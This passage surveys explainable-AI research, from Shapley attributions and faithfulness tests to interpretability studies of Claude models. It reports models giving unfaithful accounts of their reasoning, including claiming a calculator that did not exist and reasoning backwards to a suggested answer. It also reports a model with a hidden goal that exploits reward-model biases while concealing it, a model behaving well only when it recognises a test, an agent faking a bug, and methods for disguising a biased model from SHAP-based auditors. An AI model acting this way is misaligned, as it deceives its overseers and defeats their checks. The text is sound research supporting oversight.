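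So the loan example doesn't refute Shapley values, in my view of the arithmetic or anyone's who labels the numbers properly.

 It shows only that a score measured against the average applicant is a poor answer to the question of what guaranteed the refusal.

A harder case comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Their model has two yes-or-no inputs and returns a number. If the first input is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when it is 1. Take the case where both inputs are 1. The first input alone guarantees the output, and nothing but a change to the first input can alter it. The averages are 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with the first input fixed and 5/4 with the second fixed, so the Shapley values are

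first input: 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

second input: 1/2 × (5/4 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/4

The input that determines the output gets a Shapley value of zero, and the other input gets all the credit. These are still the correct Shapley values, because the first input raises the average output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. But few people who see a zero on a chart of "feature importance" will think of two effects cancelling out. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in models whose output varies smoothly, so the problem isn't confined to simple yes-or-no models. Nobody knows how often it occurs in large practical models, partly because their exact Shapley values take too long to compute.

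The critics would keep Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the problem is v(S), the function that people feed into it. Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output with a test that sets v(S) to 1 if the facts in S guarantee the output, and to 0 otherwise. For the refused applicant, only {N, G} and the full set pass. The formula then gives income 0 and the other two facts 1/2 each. These scores agree with the sufficient reasons, but they no longer show that her income helped her.

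They also compared SHAP with nuSHAP, their tool for estimating the corrected scores, giving both tools the same samples. They measured how much the two rankings of the top features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1, and report "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.70 on another small dataset, but 0.05 on one of the larger tables and 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. The experiment shows that the two scores often differ in practice, but not which is better, unless we assume that importance should follow relevance, which is the point in dispute.

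### How practitioners deal with disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the raw scores, which they didn't consider comparable, and looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs.

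The researchers based six measures on these habits. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top features that two explanations share. For the refused applicant, N and G have the two largest Shapley values, while the surrogate that weights all cases equally ranks I first. The two methods share one of their top two features, so their feature agreement is 0.5. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or sign.

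They then compared six methods on four datasets, covering criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. The other four use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, so they usually need access to the model itself. On a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which has 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to less than 10% of the top words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of a picture (a rank correlation of about 0.90), but two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

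In a separate online study, 25 people (24 according to the paper's introduction) each compared five pairs of explanations. In 68% of their responses, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When explanations disagreed and they had to choose one, they picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and the gradient method Gradient × Input only 7.0%. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, or that its explanation fitted their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying, because someone who suspects nothing about the postcode will prefer the explanation that leaves it out.

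Krishna and colleagues' most quoted figure is that 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. It appears to rest on the 14 participants who said they had met the problem at work. Of these, seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Fourteen people are enough to show that the difficulty is real, but too few for a reliable percentage.

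Some of the disagreement seems to arise because two methods compute different quantities, without either being wrong. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and both take the size of the input into account. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output with the same features, comparing their reference points and averages, and measuring their approximation errors before concluding that they really disagree.

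Those checks help an honest engineer more than they help the applicant. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that ten algorithms for finding counterfactuals gave widely varying explanations for one person in an Australian credit dataset, and warns that a bank could hide discrimination by choosing a convenient one. In our example, a lender who would rather not deal with guarantors could tell the applicant only about the default. The counterfactual would be true, but she would think there was nothing she could do. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that others see a benefit in variety, and a lender who wanted to help her could use it to find the change that suits her best.

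### The cost of a guarantee

Sampled queries can't guarantee that a reason is sufficient, and establishing that guarantee takes a lot of computation. A standard procedure starts with all the facts and tries to drop them one at a time. For the refused applicant, it drops income, because the remaining facts still guarantee the refusal. It then tries to drop the default and the missing guarantor, but has to restore each. This takes three checks, each covering at most four possible applicants.

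An image of 784 black or white pixels needs only 784 sufficiency checks, but a single check may cover more cases than any computer could try. A program therefore has to reason mathematically about the model's parameters, which is impossible with a closed box because its parameters are hidden. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so its guarantee covers only those cases.

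How hard it is to find a sufficient reason depends on the type of model. Marquis and colleagues report that a program can find one quickly for a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a branching series of questions. For a random forest, where many trees vote, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the forest grows. In practice, their programs often still found one, for example for a ten-tree forest that distinguishes handwritten fours from nines. The reasons can be long. Across 20 datasets, the average length of a sufficient reason for a decision tree ranged from about 4 to 37 conditions.

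Finding the shortest sufficient reason is harder than finding one from which nothing can be dropped. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding the shortest is NP-hard even for decision trees and belongs to a still harder class for neural networks. The smallest counterfactual is easy to find for a tree but NP-hard for a neural network. Requiring the facts to fix the output in only, say, 95% of cases would avoid some very long reasons, but it can make the computation even harder. The corrected Shapley scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which accepts that SHAP has theoretical drawbacks, points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of model. Any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features must be at least as hard to compute.

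Recent work tries to reduce the computation the checks need for neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons that behave alike over a limited range of inputs, then looks for explanations in the resulting smaller network. *FAME* (2026) uses a related approximation to explain a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Exact methods are impractical for a network of that size. FAME's explanations may include more pixels than necessary, so the method also estimates how far they could be from a minimal one. Even this network is tiny compared with a large language model, where anyone relying on inputs and outputs alone can test only a sample of the possible inputs.

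## Discovering reasons inside the model and in what it says about itself

Anyone who has the model's files can record the numbers it computes between input and output, and change some of them midway to see what happens to the answer. Most of the research described here concerns large language models. Researchers can also ask these models why they gave an answer, which is much easier.

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes one token at a time. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. The list starts as little more than a code for the token itself, and by the last layer it determines what the model will write next. A pattern in these numbers that encodes information is called an internal representation. These patterns are unlabelled, and examining one neuron at a time does little to show what they encode. According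 to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a neuron typically performs several unrelated functions, perhaps because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

### Finding a feature

Suppose the bank's engineers want to know whether their neural network has picked up the applicants' race, which isn't on the form. They take several thousand applicants whose race they know, record the network's activity at one layer, and fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts race from the activity. If the probe works on new applicants, the layer contains information about race.

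A probe that detects race in a layer doesn't show that the network uses race. If postcode tracks race, the probe may succeed on a layer that merely passes the postcode along. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) makes this general point about probes and adds that each one measures a single concept that a researcher thought of in advance.

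A sparse autoencoder doesn't need the concept in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each recorded pattern of activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary at the same time. Researchers call the items features. In the basic version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where x is the recorded activity, x̂ is the version rebuilt from the dictionary, and each f is the strength of one feature, which can't be negative. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, or strong ones, and λ sets how much this matters.

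A toy example, again with invented figures, shows how the two terms interact. A layer has two neurons, with activity 3 and 4. The dictionary contains feature A, which stands for the activity (1, 0), feature B for (0, 1), and feature C for (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C rebuild the activity exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours C. Reducing the coefficient of C from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but cuts the penalty to 0.495, which lowers the total slightly to 0.4975.

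C gives a shorter description, so training favours it whether or not the later layers use C as a unit. A feature found this way is a hypothesis about what the model represents. A person or another language model then labels the feature by reading the passages where it is most active, and the label is a second hypothesis.

### Changing a feature

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

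The researchers found features for Texas that were active although the word wasn't in the prompt. They suppressed these and switched on the features for California, which they had found using a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is the same experiment as changing the postcode on a loan application, except that the researchers changed an intermediate step inside the model instead of an input. They also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so even for this simple question, the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

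### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find one for a single prompt.

They start with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It uses the activity at one layer to predict what the neurons in that layer and later ones will contribute, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity it was given. Like the autoencoder's, its training loss combines a reconstruction error, here summed over the layers, with a penalty on active features. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active for each token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

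Replacing the neurons with the features gives a surrogate called the replacement model. In a smaller test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add back whatever the features fail to reproduce as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, at the values it had in the original model. These two steps force the outputs to match exactly, so the match is not evidence that both models work in the same way.

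With attention and the other nonlinear parts frozen, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple arithmetic:

contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The sum of the contributions arriving at a feature determines how active it is. An attribution graph shows all these contributions, from the prompt through the features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand. Finally, they suppress or boost a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

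### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can map a feature completely. Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, they found two kinds of computation running in parallel.

The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The other path estimates the size of the answer. Features for rough values activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". Together, the two results favour 95.

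The features for pairs exist for a mathematical reason. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, which we can set to zero. Here the total is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, u(a) + v(b). Suppose a single feature could detect every pair that adds up to 5. It would be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so

u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

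[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. The model needs an intermediate step, and the features for pairs of final digits provide it, like a memorized addition table.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum and taken the last digit from 9 plus 9. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, whereas by the same logic 6 plus 6 should have given 92. They warn against reading too much into such numbers.

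The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the procedure it described. Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation didn't match the computation because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to its parameters produced correct sums.

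Suppressing the last-digit features left the features for rough size mostly intact. This is evidence against carrying, because if the model had carried, the ones should have affected the tens. The answer 98 is weaker evidence and doesn't by itself rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The graph is incomplete, so some carrying could still be hidden in the error nodes, but nothing in the experiments suggests it.

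The model's account is also partly correct, since the model does look up 6 + 9. It would be a good "justification" in the ISO/IEC draft's sense, because carrying the 1 proves that the answer is 95. It fails only as a "rationale", an account of what caused the output.

The model also used the feature for 6 and 9 to predict the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998. A tester who only asked the model sums would be unlikely to discover that it uses the same component to date a journal and to add 36 and 59. But components are easy to mislabel, even in arithmetic. Working from examples of text alone, the researchers first took the feature for 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5". They corrected the mistake because they could check every possible sum, but no such check exists for a feature about, say, refusing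 harmful requests.

Lindsey and colleagues reported in March 2025 that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The examples they published come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The figure is their own rough judgement of how often they felt they had learned something, not how often they were right.

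### Asking the model

Despite the addition case, a model's own explanations may still have some value as evidence. When someone asks the model how it got 95, it processes the whole conversation, and attention lets it draw on its activity at earlier tokens, so it could give an accurate report. But it can also write a convincing answer from what people usually say about sums, and the reader can't tell which kind of answer they have been given.

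Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, often called a chain of thought, has a better claim to be part of the cause. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so a written intermediate result can do real work. It can also be decoration. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

- In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out the steps and did compute the root of 64 internally.
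- In a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.
- In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

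When the researchers changed the suggested answer in the last case, the model's written steps changed to reach the new one. Anyone could run that test without looking inside the model, and it would show that the suggestion mattered. The graph also shows how it mattered, through a division that the model never mentioned. Three chosen examples can't show how common this is, but separate experiments on faithfulness try to measure it.

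Even honest written reasoning is incomplete, because the model computes each token through many layers whose intermediate results don't appear in the text. For example, the model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas without writing the intermediate step, "Texas".

### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal representations that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the words the model writes, now or later. In a single context, the effect depends on what the model happens to be doing, so they average it over a thousand prompts:

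J = average of ∂(activity at the last layer) / ∂(activity at this layer)

Multiplying the current activity by J, then by the table the model uses to turn its last layer into words, gives every token in its vocabulary a score, after some rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens are those this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component of the model's activity with the ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

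The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, to test whether the "spider" component contained a trace of "8" that would have let the spider swap change the answer directly. The spider swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than the answer swap, before the model had computed an answer.

These components, which the researchers call the J-space, are a small part of the model's activity. When they split the model's representation of a concept in two, the J-space part typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance. In an experiment where the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, swapping the J-space part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

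Another experiment suggests one reason self-explanations go wrong. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Its report relied on separate information from its writing, so the report could be wrong while the writing was fine. The researchers repeated this with only eight passages, but the contrast between the reports and the writing was nearly total.

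However, self-reports sometimes do reflect what is happening inside the model. In a further test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, then injected a concept such as "lightning" while it read the question. The model named the concept in most trials. They also found that removing the most active J-space components hurt performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space, which would mean that the written steps contribute to the answer.

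The lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input) appears as two words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them, and some lists make no sense. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. This showed the order of the steps, but not how the model added 4 to 17.

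The paper's title refers to a theory from neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a response by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's developers. They report that the study was still changing while they wrote, partly because of their questions.

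### Training models to describe activity

A ranked list of words describes a model's activity only crudely, so other researchers try to describe it in sentences. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several approaches. One inserts the recorded activity into a prompt and has the same model describe it. Another trains a model to answer questions about activity given to it as input.

A third approach, the natural-language autoencoder, works like a sparse autoencoder but uses text instead of a list of features. It turns a pattern of activity into a written description, then tries to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. If the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, the description must have carried most of the information.

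These methods can express relations and longer concepts that the Jacobian lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues warn that they require much more computation and may produce descriptions with no basis in the activity. A model trained to answer questions about activity may give a fluent guess when the input is unlike its training data. Accurate reconstruction of the activity from a description is stronger evidence, but the system could in principle use odd phrasing as a code, so the words may not carry the meaning a human reader would take from them. Researchers would still have to alter the activity and check whether the result is what the description led them to expect.

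Training a model to talk about itself may also change the behaviour it is supposed to describe. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruption on cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the ethics-related components that training had added to the J-space raised the score back to 0.22. Such training may help make models more honest, but it complicates explaining the original model, because the trained model no longer behaves in quite the same way.

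### What inside access adds, and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. It had learned to exploit known biases in the programs that score a language model's answers during training. From outside, a tester would see odd habits, such as ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself or recommending chocolate for soup. Asking the model about these habits would be unlikely to help, because training had also penalised it for mentioning that it exploited the biases.

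Inside the model, one feature for these biases was active in all 100 short chats the researchers tried, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text without the chat format. Suppressing the group of bias-related features cut the probability that the model would start the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. So the features connected habits that had looked unrelated. The connection was weaker for the chocolate habit, which came mostly from other pathways, apparently because training had also taught it to the model directly. The researchers had the advantage of knowing that there was a goal to find.

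Gurnee and colleagues describe a case that is even harder to detect by querying. During some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these components, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. A tester who saw only the outputs would have had no reason to doubt the model's original good behaviour.

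Attribution graphs leave large gaps of their own. Because the method freezes attention, it can't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on text following the letter B, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In the cosine problem, the graph showed how the model used the suggested answer, but not why it attended to the suggestion. When the model refused a request for password-stealing software that a user had written with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

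For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues say that a search for dangerous reasoning with their present method would very likely miss some of it. They would count a search that finds nothing as only weak evidence that the model is safe.

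## Testing whether the reasons found are the real ones

When an engineer reports that the applicant was refused because of her salary, or a language model writes that it carried the 1, somebody has to check whether the report is true. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it states what really produced the behaviour, and plausible if it convinces its readers. The bank's letter blaming the applicant's salary was plausible but unfaithful. An engineer who traces the refusal to her postcode has a faithful explanation, but his manager may not believe it.

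Asking people whether an explanation looks right is a poor test of faithfulness. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whether or not they are correct. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that a more faithful explanation does not always help people understand a system better.

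Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a large model's behaviour, so testers can't check an explanation against one. Instead, they work out what else should happen if the explanation is true, and check whether it does. False explanations sometimes pass these checks, and true ones sometimes fail.

### Changing the cited facts, or holding them fixed

A change test alters the facts that an explanation cites and leaves everything else alone. The output should change if those facts mattered. A sufficiency test keeps the cited facts and varies everything else. The output should stay the same if those facts were enough to determine it.

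The small loan rule approves anyone with a steady income and either a clean record or a guarantor. Our applicant has a steady income, a past default and no guarantor. Here is how four explanations of her refusal do on the two tests:

| Explanation | Result if the cited facts change | Refusals if only the cited facts stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| steady income | still refused | 1 of 4 |
| past default | approved | 3 of 4 |
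| no guarantor | approved | 3 of 4 |
| past default and no guarantor | approved | 2 of 2 |

Income fails both tests. The default and the missing guarantor each pass the change test but fail the sufficiency test, and only the two together pass both.

An explanation can also pass the sufficiency test and fail the change test. A different applicant might have no steady income, a past default and no guarantor. Her lack of income guarantees the refusal, but a steady income wouldn't get her the loan, because the default and the missing guarantor guarantee the refusal too. No single change reverses the decision, so a program that changed one answer at a time would report that nothing on her form mattered. Testers can change several answers together, but a form with 20 questions has more than a million possible groups of answers to change.

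For some models, a program can check sufficiency by logical reasoning. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) applied such a check to explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which produces if-then rules. On most datasets, none of the three was correct every time. SHAP did best, usually getting more than 80% of its explanations right, compared with more than 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME. These figures come from the more lenient version of the check, which ignored combinations of facts that can't occur in reality.

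### Removing parts of the input

With images, testers usually measure faithfulness by deletion. They blank out the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and record how far the model's accuracy falls. They treat a large fall as evidence that the model relied on those pixels.

A photograph with many blanked pixels looks unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model may fail because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model on the blanked pictures, but their result then applies to the retrained model, which may rely on different pixels from the original.

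*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a subtler problem with a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, although blood pressure depends on age. Suppose (the figures are invented) that healthy young patients have a reading of 110, and that illness and old age each add 20. Half of the patients are old, and half of each age group are ill. A reading of 130 could come from a healthy old patient or an ill young one. A model that subtracts 20 for old patients diagnoses everyone correctly. Without the patient's age, it would have to guess whenever the reading was 130, and its accuracy would fall to 75%.

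A removal test would therefore correctly report that age is important to this model, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that old people are more likely to have the disease. Haufe and colleagues call such an input a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another input. They report that LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and the usual versions of SHAP can all give importance to suppressors.

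Whether age affects the diagnosis here depends on whether we change only the record or the patient's actual age. If someone edits a healthy old patient's record to say that she is young, the model no longer subtracts 20 from her reading of 130, and it wrongly diagnoses her as ill. But if she really were young, her reading would be 110, and the model would still correctly call her healthy. Editing the record tests how the model's formula uses age, which is not always what the doctor wants to know.

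### Randomising the model

In the 2010s, researchers often judged saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an explanation method scores highly, by how sensible they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed instead destroying what a network has learned and checking whether the map changes, as it should if the map explains what the network learned.

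"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's output. The first test replaced the learned parameters of a photograph classifier with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the map after each step with the original. The second test shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a network could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

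Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores larger regions of the picture using the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that scans for visual patterns). Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its map hardly changed even when every parameter was random, so it can't help anyone find a fault in the network. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the map looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. Such a map can look convincing because a bird's outline seems like a sensible thing for a classifier to use in a photograph of a bird.

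For some methods, the result depended on how they compared the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. When they included the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they began randomising layers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, which used the same test in 2025, also found that the degree of similarity depended on the measure.

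*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes also depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. A likely explanation is that in a photograph of a single bird, a faithful map and an outline highlight mostly the same pixels, so the original test could hardly distinguish them.

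Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because even a useless method can pass. For example, a method that computed its scores by scrambling the network's parameters would pass, since new parameters would give it completely different scores.

### Planting a known reason

Testers can also choose the right answer in advance. They build a dataset in which a chosen feature determines the label, train a model on it, and check whether the explanation method finds that feature. Haufe and colleagues list several such datasets, including brain scans with artificial lesions and texts balanced by gender.

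A faithful explanation can score poorly on this kind of test, because testers know what they put into the data but not what the model learned from it. If the artificial lesions have slightly blurred edges, for example, the model may have learned to look for blur. An explanation that highlighted the edges would then be faithful, but it would be marked wrong.

*Feature salience* (2026) added watermarks and brightness changes to images. These were tied to the label in some training sets and unrelated to it in others. The explanations depended on how noticeable a feature was rather than how much it revealed about the label. The paper adds that attributions alone can't show whether a model uses a watermark as a shortcut or has learned to cancel it out. An engineer would want to repair only the first kind of model.

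Testers can be sure what rule a model follows if they write it themselves. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to test whether a dishonest company could hide a biased model from an auditor. Its models decided ordinary cases by race alone or, for German loan applicants, by gender alone. LIME and SHAP query a model on altered cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. The models detected most of these unrealistic cases and applied a harmless rule to them.

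LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case in the two crime datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise removed the protected attribute from first place in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and set-up. The models built to fool SHAP also agreed with the original biased rule on only 75% to 91% of ordinary cases.

So if a company has something to hide, an explanation that shows no discrimination is little evidence that its model doesn't discriminate. The experiment gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such disguises. An auditor could also compare the model's decisions on real applications from men and women, because the disguised loan model would still discriminate there.

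### Intervening inside the model

Someone with access to the model's files can apply the change test to an internal feature by suppressing or replacing it and checking whether the answer changes as the feature's label implies. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they replaced Texas with California.

A large enough push can produce activity that never occurs in normal use, and the answer may then change only because the push disrupted the model. Testers can guard against this by pushing an unrelated part of the activity and comparing the effects, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped the part of a concept that lay outside the J-space. A real cause can also appear to have no effect if another route leads to the same answer, just as the applicant with three problems on her form is still refused if she fixes only one.

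An experiment can also give the expected result when the label is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues first labelled the feature for "6 and 9" as "the sum ends in 5". Suppressing it should disrupt the last digit of 36 + 59 under both labels, so that experiment could not have revealed the mistake. Testers need an experiment where the expected result depends on which label is right, such as suppressing the feature during 32 + 43, where the sum ends in 5 but there is no 6 or 9.

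### A limit on what attributions can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some common questions, a family of attribution methods can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. Even a good test may therefore not tell practitioners which of these methods to trust for those questions.

The family consists of methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores for a case x add up to the model's output minus its average output over a reference set:

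φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher salary would raise her score, and the model depends on salary alone. The two properties then force the attribution for salary to equal her score minus the average score. Suppose two such models, A and B, both give her a score of 5 at her salary of 36,000 and both have an average score of 3, so both attribute +2 to her salary. At 37,000, model A gives her a score of 6 and model B gives her 4. The averages can still match because model B can give higher scores to people who earn far more than she does. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a raise would improve her score.

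The theorem generalises this example. Take any two ways in which the output could respond to an input near the case in question, say rising and falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the attributions. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that behave in the first way, that the rule identifies the behaviour correctly. Let sensitivity be the same for models that behave in the second way. Then

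specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee more than a coin toss.

The theorem has two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the case, and the reference set includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour near the case with many different behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

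Under these assumptions, a positive score doesn't imply that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

The theorem does not cover the small loan rule, because the rule's inputs are yes-or-no answers, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values. It also does not cover linear models, or plain gradients if the user asks only about small enough changes. Users can also query the model repeatedly instead of using attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the output can't change faster than a known rate.

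The theorem concerns the worst case, so these methods may work better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables of data and three sets of images, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. This is fairly strong evidence against using SHAP to advise people on what to change, at least for neural networks.

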